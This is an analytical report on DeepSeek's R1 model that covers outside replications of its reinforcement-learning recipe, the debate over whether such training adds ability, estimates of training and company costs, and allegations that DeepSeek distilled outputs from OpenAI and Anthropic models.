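
| Work | Date | Starting model | Training | 2024 AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero, by Pan and colleagues | January 2025 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning on Countdown | no score |
| s1, by Muennighoff and colleagues | January 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation of 1,000 Gemini examples | 56.7 |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems | 50 |
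| Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Hu and colleagues | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning on 129,000 problems | 48.1 |
| Open-R1, first step, by Hugging Face | May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitation of 350,000 R1 examples | 52.7 |

None of these groups trained a model close to R1's 671 billion parameters, and none trained its own base model for the purpose. Even running R1 to produce examples was difficult. Hugging Face could fit it on 16 H100s, but long answers filled the remaining memory so fast that the team moved to 32. Training a model of that size takes even more memory.

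The closest attempt at a full-scale rerun came 18 months after R1, from a team backed by Ant Group, a large Chinese financial technology company. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) applied R1-Zero's approach to a base model with 1 trillion parameters, using 320 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Most of the team work at Ant Group or Renmin University. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. It scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, whose questions its base model is less likely to have seen.

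DeepSeek's formula also needed fixes here. Tang and colleagues used separate programs to generate answers and to update the model, and the two programs calculated very slightly different probabilities for the same token. In trials on a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, those rounding differences built up until training collapsed within about 800 steps. Hu and colleagues had found that training went best without the penalty for drift, but removing it here also caused a collapse, so advice that works for one model and set of software can evidently fail for another.

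Size helped a great deal. The 104-billion-parameter model reached only 71.7% on the 2024 AIME after 5,200 steps, while the trillion-parameter one passed 89% after 3,600. The smaller model scored 86.2% when the team instead fine-tuned it on the larger one's reasoning. DeepSeek had seen the same pattern with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Does the training add ability?

The replications showed that reinforcement learning raises scores. Researchers then argued about why, and some suspected that the training only brought out abilities the base model already had.

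Liu and colleagues reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that base models, including DeepSeek's V3-Base, sometimes re-examine their own work before any reinforcement learning. This makes R1-Zero's "aha moment" somewhat less surprising. The finding is compatible with DeepSeek's word counts, since training could have made an occasional behavior constant.

Their other objection was that GRPO divides each answer's effect on the model by the answer's length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.00058 when it is 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer much less than each token of a short one, which could explain some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers.

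In later experiments, the ByteDance team also found that this weighting let answers grow unhealthily long, but Tang and colleagues found that it kept length flat and that giving every token equal weight made answers grow. Tang's team still saw the underlying problem, as their model's answers kept getting longer on easy questions that it already answered correctly at the first attempt. Longer reasoning alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to think harder.

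*Spurious Rewards*, also from 2025, cast doubt on the replications' scores. Shao and colleagues rewarded models' answers at random, and some models, mainly Qwen models, still improved at mathematics. Nearly all the replications started from Qwen, so their higher scores don't necessarily mean that the models learned from being rewarded for correct answers. This is less of a problem for R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 and Ring-Zero, which started from other base models.

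Yue and colleagues (2025) made the most influential challenge, by giving models many attempts at each question. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt per question, but that base models caught up and could overtake them with many. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not expand the range of problems it can solve.

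A made-up example shows how both halves of the finding can be true. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 1% to 45%, while the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

Two papers from 2026 have narrowed the disagreement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* attributes the drop to excessive training on problems that the model can already solve. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) The researchers tracked a fixed set of problems that the base model had failed, and a fair number became solvable during ordinary training. When they trained a model only on questions it had got wrong in all eight attempts, it beat the base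 model even when both had 256 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* attributes the losses to problems where the base model sometimes finds the right answer but more often settles on a wrong one. Training can then reinforce the wrong answer.

Tang and colleagues saw both effects, one after the other. Their model's success rate over 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate on a single attempt kept rising. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening. But they describe the early gains as abilities that were already dormant in the base model, and say that reinforcement learning cannot add mathematics the base model lacked.

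The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a failed test cannot distinguish an absent ability from a very rare one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but attributes their creation to the larger system that combines rewards with search, interaction or new information. The s1 result points towards abilities already present, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that if 1,000 examples suffice, the capacity to reason must have been latent in the model. On the whole, the evidence suggests that R1-style training extends what the model can do somewhat early on, but mostly makes rare successes reliable. That is still a very large change for anyone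 using the model if the chance of success rises from 1% to 90%.

### What a published method gives a follower

Whichever side of that dispute is right, the recipe is of little use without a good base model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, judged soon after R1's release that most of the difficulty was in getting a strong, cheap and fast base model.

The method spread quickly. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. Once DeepSeek had published, outsiders got the method working on a toy problem in four days and matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter result in 56 days. The tasks differed greatly in size, so the ratio of these periods is not an exact measure of how much time publication saves. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all the work on reinforcement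 learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

Base models can also spread quickly if their owners release them. The small teams could do serious work because Alibaba gave Qwen away. DeepSeek had also published the far larger V3-Base, but outsiders stopped at 32 billion parameters, most likely because they lacked computing power, which is harder to share.

Some companies may have been able to replicate R1 at full scale, even though none did so publicly. A company with its own base model and thousands of chips had strong reason to use DeepSeek's recipe in its next product and little reason to publish a faithful copy of R1. The method may have been the main thing such a company lacked, so DeepSeek's paper probably shortened the lag most for the followers already closest to the frontier.

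## What R1 cost to train

A company with a strong base model and plenty of chips could use DeepSeek's recipe quickly. Two figures from DeepSeek shaped most estimates of how many companies could afford to get that far. In December 2024, it put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. In September 2025, eight months after R1's release, it put the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000. DeepSeek calculated both figures by multiplying the chip time of the successful training runs by an assumed rental price, so neither is the amount it paid.

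### How DeepSeek arrived at the figures

V3-Base needed 180,000 GPU-hours for every trillion tokens of text, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Two shorter stages, which taught the model to handle long texts and to hold a conversation, bring the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

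The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that training took 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1, both on 512 H800 GPUs. Creating the fine-tuning examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The supplement writes the number of GPUs as "64*8", which becomes 648 if the asterisk is dropped. The correct number is 512, because 648 GPUs running for 198 hours would have used about 128,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek lists 101,000 for R1-Zero.

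| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: conversation | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| All stages | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $294,000 comes on top of V3's cost and makes up 5% of the combined total. A developer could train R1 for that amount only if it already had V3-Base. DeepSeek gave V3-Base away, so other developers can start from it without paying to train it themselves.

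The R1 figures are also less precise than they look. DeepSeek describes R1's own run as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four full days are 96 hours, and the extra 16 hours would add about $16,000 to the cost.

### Whether the figures are plausible

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated V3's cost. Epoch AI checked the figure soon after R1's release by working out how much arithmetic the training must have required. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, so 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require

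6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI assumed that an H800 can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, 2.664 million GPU-hours would allow about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. V3's training used 23% of that maximum, which is an unremarkable share. The share would have been implausibly high if the reported cost were too low to believe. Epoch AI found it odder that V3 had cost so much, and attributed this to the traffic between chips that a mixture of experts creates.

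Anyone can count V3's parameters, but the check also relies on DeepSeek's reported number of training tokens, which outsiders can't verify. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much text, the true cost would be about $11 million. The reported cost would then be a serious misstatement, but V3 would still have been cheap to train.

Before DeepSeek had disclosed anything about R1's additional training, Epoch AI also estimated its cost at around $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later gave. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 answers per training step, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, and called this its largest uncertainty. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the experiment, DeepSeek used only 512. If R1-Zero also used 512, it generated less than 1% of the text Epoch AI had assumed, but its run cost about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for that stage. The chips must then have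 done very little arithmetic per hour. This is plausible because a model generates one token at a time and a batch has to wait for its longest answers.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that DeepSeek's first R1 paper left out the amount of computing because it would have revealed a larger stock of chips than the company wanted to admit. If the supplement is accurate, though, R1's final training took less than two weeks and used a quarter as many chips as V3's. Even Epoch AI's higher estimate did not require a hidden stock of chips.

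### From the final run to the whole company

DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report that its total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments", meaning earlier work and trial runs that change one part of a design to see what it contributes. Many people reacting to the total missed that sentence. DeepSeek's cost figures for R1 have the same gap. Before the full-scale runs, DeepSeek tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips. The supplement gives no cost for those trials, the failed attempts with smaller models, or the abandoned work on tree search.

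Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the American institute Ai2, tried to estimate the missing costs in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He put V3's pretraining experiments at two to four times the reported compute, or $11 million to $22 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. He inferred this from how labs usually work, which is to test ideas in thousands of runs on small models so that they waste little time on full-size runs. His own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for one release.

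Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thought that salaries could easily exceed $10 million a year. Buying the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would have cost far more, about $61 million at his H100 price of $30,000 each. That is 11 times the figure for the training run. He estimated the whole company's costs at about $500 million a year, but he did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips, and he relied on other people's estimates of how many it had.

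Patel and colleagues made the highest estimate. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The Hopper generation also includes the H20, which Nvidia made for China and which has much less computing power. From this chip count, they estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion and that running them cost $944 million over an unspecified period. They were "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

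| What the figure covers | Estimate | Source | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's final runs and data | $294,000 | DeepSeek | Its own count of GPU-hours, assumed rent |
| V3's final run | $5.576 million | DeepSeek | Its own count of GPU-hours, assumed rent |
| V3's pretraining experiments | $11–22 million | Interconnects | Usual practice at other laboratories |
| One year of the whole company | About $500 million | Interconnects | Other people's chip counts, a market price, a guess at salaries |
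| Servers bought | $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues | A belief about the fleet, with no named source |
| Running the servers | $944 million | Patel and colleagues | The same belief |

The larger cost estimates rest on weaker evidence. Patel and colleagues cite no document or named person for the 50,000 chips, and they say that DeepSeek shared them with its parent, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. Other people repeated the number, which made it look better supported than it was. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei used it to argue that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly below that of American laboratories. He attributed the number to SemiAnalysis, warned that it might be wrong, and corrected his earlier statements in interviews that all 50,000 chips were H100s. Lambert's upper estimate also came from Patel.

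If the estimate of 50,000 chips is right, V3's final run used a small part of DeepSeek's computing capacity. That many chips would provide the run's 2.788 million GPU-hours in about 56 hours. Even if DeepSeek had only half as many, the run would have used less than a tenth of them.

### Comparing one final run with another

Claims that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions compared the cost of a single training run with entire budgets. A fairer comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. According to Lambert, training it took 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, or about $62 million at the same $2 an hour.

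Most of that difference comes from the models' design, since Llama uses 11 times as many parameters per token and the two were trained on similar amounts of text. V3's 8-bit arithmetic should have widened the gap further, but its chips spent too much time waiting for data. Meta was also not the most efficient of V3's competitors. According to Epoch AI, even the much smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train as V3 and scored well below it.

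Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, compared V3 with a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train and that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in training it. He gave no exact figure, but if the cost was between $20 million and $50 million, Sonnet cost between 3.6 and nine times as much as V3. Amodei had reasons to play V3 down, since he runs a competitor and campaigns for stricter controls on chip exports. But he could have made V3 look less impressive by leaving out Sonnet's cost and discussing only quality.

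### Whether V3 was on the existing trend

Amodei's main claim was that V3 was "on-trend at best". The cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling for years, he argued, so a newer model ought to be cheaper. His reasoning amounts to a formula:

expected saving = *g*^*t* × *q*

Here *g* is the factor by which the cost of a fixed capability falls each year, *t* is the time between the two models in years, and *q* is the further saving expected because the newer model is weaker. Amodei guessed that *g* was about 4 and *q* about 2, and rounded the result to an eightfold saving.

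That rounding slightly favours his case. He also described V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and over that period a fourfold yearly fall would cut costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, not 4. With his allowance for quality, V3 should have been 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper to train. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is within that range.

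Amodei's claim holds up, but his inputs are uncertain. In 2020 his team published a yearly factor of only 1.68 for improvements in algorithms. He thought progress had sped up since then, and his newer factor also included hardware and other efficiencies. With the old factor, the expected saving would be about threefold, and V3 would have beaten the trend. V3 would have fallen short if the factor were 10, a faster estimate that Patel and colleagues attribute to Amodei. These figures can't settle whether V3 was slightly ahead of the trend or slightly behind it, but they do rule out that it beat the trend by a factor of a hundred.

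V3 looks much more unusual when compared with Llama. If training costs fell fourfold a year, a model would be only 1.8 times cheaper after the five months between the two releases, but V3 used 11 times fewer GPU-hours and got better results. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two comparisons is that the leading closed laboratories had already found similar savings and kept them private. Epoch AI guessed at the time that DeepSeek still trailed them in software efficiency. DeepSeek showed the public and other developers behind the leaders how to achieve such savings.

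Costs have kept falling since. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of using a model that reaches a given score was dropping 13-fold a year. That rate is not directly comparable with Amodei's fourfold decline, which was mainly about training. A model that needs less computing to train often needs less to run, but prices to users also depend on competition and profit margins.

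Even the rate at which prices fall depends heavily on what researchers measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites work that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on the 2024 AIME. A single rate is therefore a poor guide to how soon a particular capability will become cheap.

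### DeepSeek's spending in 2026

DeepSeek's later spending suggests that V3's price was not a fair measure of what it takes to stay near the frontier. In the first seven months of 2026, the company spent about 11 billion yuan (roughly $1.6 billion) on renting AI servers and buying chips and other equipment, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. In all of 2025 it had spent about 1.2 billion yuan. The Information's report, *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, cites two unnamed people with knowledge of the company's finances, who put revenue for the same seven months at about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million).

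That is a 16-fold increase in monthly spending. In seven months DeepSeek spent about as much as Patel and colleagues had estimated for its entire server fleet at the start of 2025. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of these numbers, and the many articles repeating them are all based on one leak.

The leaked accounts also provide a rough check on the estimates from early 2025. The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* gives a net loss of 935 million yuan for 2025. Adding the year's small revenue to that loss suggests total costs of about 980 million yuan, or somewhat over $140 million. This is less than a third of Lambert's $500 million estimate. He may have guessed too high. But High-Flyer had paid DeepSeek's bills and shared its chips, so some of the cost may not appear in DeepSeek's accounts.

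DeepSeek kept 82.9% of the revenue from selling access to its models after paying the direct costs of running them, and 44.6% across the whole business. Serving a finished model had become profitable, but preparing the next one cost 23 times the company's revenue. Higher prices then helped bring revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion by September, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. At the earlier pace of spending, infrastructure alone would cost about $2.8 billion a year.

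Investors have paid for the difference. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* notes that a round of at least $300 million was under discussion in April 2026. DeepSeek raised more than 20 times that in June. It began a second round almost at once but suspended it in July, days after remarks about US-China competition attributed to Liang spread online, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The talks resumed in August. The round brought in 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), which relays another report by The Information.

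The two rounds total about $23 billion. Company registration records support part of this account. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China Mobile among the investors listed in November, although DeepSeek had still not given details of the round. The money is meant for training, computing and recruitment, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), which also mentions a large data centre DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia.

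DeepSeek had been content with its owner's money, but The Information reported in June 2026 that Mythos, a model from Anthropic, had alarmed the company and prompted its fundraising. 黄 (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, gives the more general explanation that running a frontier AI company for years is different from building one R1. Reinforcement learning, testing and a growing number of users need chips continuously, not only before a release. The company was also hiring for about 150 posts in a single team, when its entire staff numbered around 300.

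DeepSeek still spent far less than the leaders. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its monthly spending in that quarter was about 14 times DeepSeek's earlier in the year.

### What falling costs give followers and leaders

The price of the final run can matter more to a follower than DeepSeek's total spending, because the cost of failed experiments falls mainly on whoever runs them first. Lambert argued that if a developer released a model like V3 with its full code and training data, others could build one for roughly the published $5.6 million. DeepSeek did not release all of this, so an imitator would have to spend more, but what it did release removed much of the guesswork. Training R1 from V3-Base, which is free, took 512 chips for under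 12 days. Thousands of organisations could afford that, though they would also need engineers able to do it.

R1's step was also cheap because DeepSeek took it early. Amodei observed that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected companies to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and more, after which fewer of them would be able to keep pace. Patel and colleagues likewise expected that matching a leader's reasoning models would take longer in the future. So although the $294,000 is a good measure of what it cost to catch up with o1, it is a poor forecast of the cost of matching o1's successors.

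A follower can spend little on training and still be under pressure to spend more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. If the computing needed for any fixed capability falls fourfold a year, the rate that Patel and colleagues cite, then matching what the leader achieved *t* years ago takes 1/20^*t* of the computing used for the leader's newest model. That is less than a quarter at a lag of six months and a twentieth at a lag of a year.

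But the follower's spending must still grow fivefold a year to keep the same lag. If it held its computing constant, it would fall about six months further behind every year, because efficiency gains would offset only part of the leader's growth. These rates are rough, and the calculation assumes the follower learns of new efficiencies as soon as the leader does, but it fits what DeepSeek did between 2025 and 2026 better than the idea that clever engineering had made large budgets unnecessary.

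Leading companies benefit from the same savings. In Amodei's example, an improvement that halves costs lets a company spend $50 million on a result that used to cost $100 million. A company that has $100 million will normally still spend it all and train a better model. American laboratories could also use DeepSeek's published methods, and Patel and colleagues expected them to copy any improvement almost immediately. Cheaper training therefore lets more developers, including some that may be less careful, match existing capabilities, while the companies with the most chips can use the same methods to advance the frontier.

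## Whether R1 was trained on American models' outputs

DeepSeek's low costs would look less impressive, and its speed would be easier to explain, if R1 had learned part of its skill from the models it was catching up with. American companies have suggested this since January 2025. People who argue about it often merge three claims that need different evidence:

- The web pages that DeepSeek collected to train V3 contained text that OpenAI's models had written.
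- DeepSeek deliberately trained V3 or R1 on OpenAI's outputs.
- DeepSeek harvested data from American models on a large scale after it had released R1.

DeepSeek has admitted that the web pages it used for training contained text generated by American models, and American companies and agencies have published detailed accusations about its conduct in 2026. The evidence that DeepSeek deliberately used OpenAI's outputs to make R1 is much weaker.

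### OpenAI's text in V3's web data

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and had added no synthetic data (text that a model generates for use in training). It conceded that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base might have learned indirectly. People had been posting ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022, so any developer that crawled the web in 2024, including American ones, collected some of them. DeepSeek did not say how many of these answers were in its training data, and nobody outside the company can count them without that data.

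Such text may well have helped V3, since a clear worked answer is good training material whoever wrote it. But it can't explain how R1 matched o1. DeepSeek stopped collecting V3-Base's training data before OpenAI launched o1-preview. The answers on those pages therefore came from older models such as GPT-4o, which scored slightly lower on the 2024 AIME than DeepSeek's model did before any reinforcement learning. A model that only imitated GPT-4o could not have reached R1-Zero's score.

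### What OpenAI and Microsoft alleged

Just over a week after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details of the evidence. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported at the same time that in the autumn of 2024 security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had seen people extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's paid interface for developers. The researchers thought these people might be linked to DeepSeek.

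DeepSeek had a preview of its reasoning model online by November 2024 and a working version of R1 by December, so data collected that autumn could have gone into R1. But a company can tell from its logs only who sent requests, how many they sent and what they asked for, not what happened to the answers afterwards. A developer might collect thousands of a rival's answers to compare models or to build a test. DeepSeek said it had not tested o1 itself because access from mainland China was difficult, but that doesn't help settle the question, because a company secretly using the service would have had every reason to say the same thing.

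In a memo to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to free-ride on American work, according to TechInformed. The main allegation, as Just Security summarises it, was that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. This was more specific than what OpenAI had told the press a year earlier, because it attributed the harvesting to DeepSeek's staff and described it as deliberate. If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek was at some point willing to break OpenAI's rules to get training data. But it would still be unclear which of DeepSeek's models were trained on the data, and the memo came almost 13 months after R1's release.

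### What DeepSeek denied

Scientific American reported that Nature's referees raised the question and DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, the Ohio State researcher, called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is a modest standard, since referees normally take authors' word for what is in data they cannot see. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer and one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure the denial was true. He found it plausible mainly because other laboratories' replications suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

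The denial is also limited to examples of reasoning. DeepSeek's separate statement that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data applies only to the "cooldown phase", the last part of a base model's training, when developers usually bring in their best material. Its broader statement about web pages and e-books covers the rest of V3-Base's training. Neither statement covers the examples that DeepSeek later used to teach V3 to hold a conversation, some of which it reused for R1.

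The make-up of R1's fine-tuning data limits how much this gap could matter. Of the 804,745 examples that DeepSeek lists, 177,812 (22%) were general ones such as writing, role-play and factual questions. These were short, averaging 1,420 tokens against 6,094 for mathematics and 7,436 for code. Multiplying the counts by the average lengths gives about 4.3 billion tokens, and the general examples account for only 6% of them. If OpenAI's text got into R1 this way, it would have affected R1's conversational manner much more than its mathematics.

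According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the answers for many of those general examples, and people checked them. That leaves open whether V2.5 was itself trained on American models' outputs. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also records DeepSeek's statement that it licenses data from outside suppliers, and a supplier could have included AI-written answers without DeepSeek intending it.

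DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of the reasoning examples. The starting examples came from R1-Zero, and V3 tidied their wording and translated passages that had switched to another language. For programming, DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar site. These sites keep their test cases private, so DeepSeek had V2.5 write new ones. DeepSeek then discarded any test that a known correct program failed and kept those that known faulty programs failed. Every model in this account is DeepSeek's own. The procedure makes sense and other groups could follow it, but only the data would prove that DeepSeek used nothing else.

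### Whether DeepSeek could have copied o1's reasoning

The usual argument in DeepSeek's favour is that there was nothing to copy, because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning. Customers in autumn 2024 could have saved o1's final answers, but these had limited value for mathematics problems, because competition answers are usually already public.

This argument has become weaker. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) reported that simple attacks on closed models, using data easily available to customers, improved a student model's reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden text. So a follower can benefit from a model whose raw reasoning it never sees. The student needs further reinforcement learning after the imitation, but DeepSeek was already doing that. However, the paper studied what is possible with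 2026 interfaces, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek did anything similar in the ten weeks between o1-preview and its own preview.

R1-Zero is better evidence because, by DeepSeek's account, it was trained without reasoning examples from anyone, yet it came within about two points of R1 on the 2024 AIME. Even if DeepSeek secretly used o1's outputs in every later stage of R1's training, they can have added very little to R1's AIME score. The evidence is less clear for programming. R1's Codeforces rating was far above R1-Zero's, so the later stages, where borrowed examples could have entered, made a large difference.

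All this depends on DeepSeek having made R1-Zero as it described. The replications support its account and establish that it did not need o1's outputs. DeepSeek could still have used them, especially if doing so saved time.

### Similar style and mistaken identity

Some people looked for evidence in the models' outputs. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT, five times out of eight in one user's test. V3 would be unlikely to do this if it had learned only from human writing, but DeepSeek has admitted that the training data included many web pages on which an AI assistant is called ChatGPT. Either those pages or deliberate training on OpenAI's outputs could explain the mistake. The test could also miss deliberate use, because a careful developer would delete such phrases before training on the outputs.

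Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, tried a more systematic comparison in March 2025. It trained classifiers to recognise the style of four families of models (OpenAI's, Claude, Gemini and Llama) and applied them to texts written by R1. The classifiers attributed 74.2% of the texts to OpenAI. Copyleaks presented this as a sign that DeepSeek might have trained on OpenAI's outputs.

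The figure suggests that R1 writes more like OpenAI's models than like the other three families, but the test is a poor guide to whether R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs. Copyleaks also ran it on Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic data, and found almost no match with any of the four families, even though Microsoft had described GPT-4 as Phi-4's teacher. DeepSeek's own models also wrote or revised most of R1's fine-tuning examples, so R1 could have acquired a style that V3 had learned from the web.

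The evidence suggests that R1's mathematical reasoning is unlikely to have depended on OpenAI's outputs. It is more plausible that DeepSeek deliberately used some of OpenAI's text to train the conversational side of V3 and R1, but the public evidence does not settle this. OpenAI and Microsoft could narrow the question by publishing what the suspected accounts asked for and when. DeepSeek could also narrow it by letting an outside examiner see its fine-tuning data.

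### Accusations about later models

The accusations about DeepSeek's conduct after R1 are far more detailed. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had together generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the use broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

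Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said DeepSeek used them to collect examples of reasoning, to have Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, and to collect harmless replacements for answers to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic gave no dates for these exchanges and did not link them to a particular DeepSeek model.

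Anthropic based its attribution on network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It claimed to have traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers at the company. This is reasonable evidence of who sent the requests, although Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the figure it had given in February. Anthropic counted each company's traffic over a different period, so daily averages compare the companies more fairly than totals do.

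| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

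At that rate DeepSeek would have received more answers from Claude in one day than there were examples in R1's whole fine-tuning set. But not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek passed some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, returned Claude's answers and kept the exchanges, so the count would include work that customers had asked for. Some of the increase since February may also reflect better detection.

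On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The advisory also lists which models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. According to CyberInsider, the agencies put the volume at millions of requests and billions of tokens, taken from models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and thought that the Chinese government probably knew.

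The agencies date the activity from at least late 2024, when DeepSeek was finishing R1, which agrees with Bloomberg's earlier report about Microsoft. But CyberInsider gives that date as the start of the six companies' activity as a whole, so it doesn't establish that DeepSeek was among the earliest or that R1 benefited.

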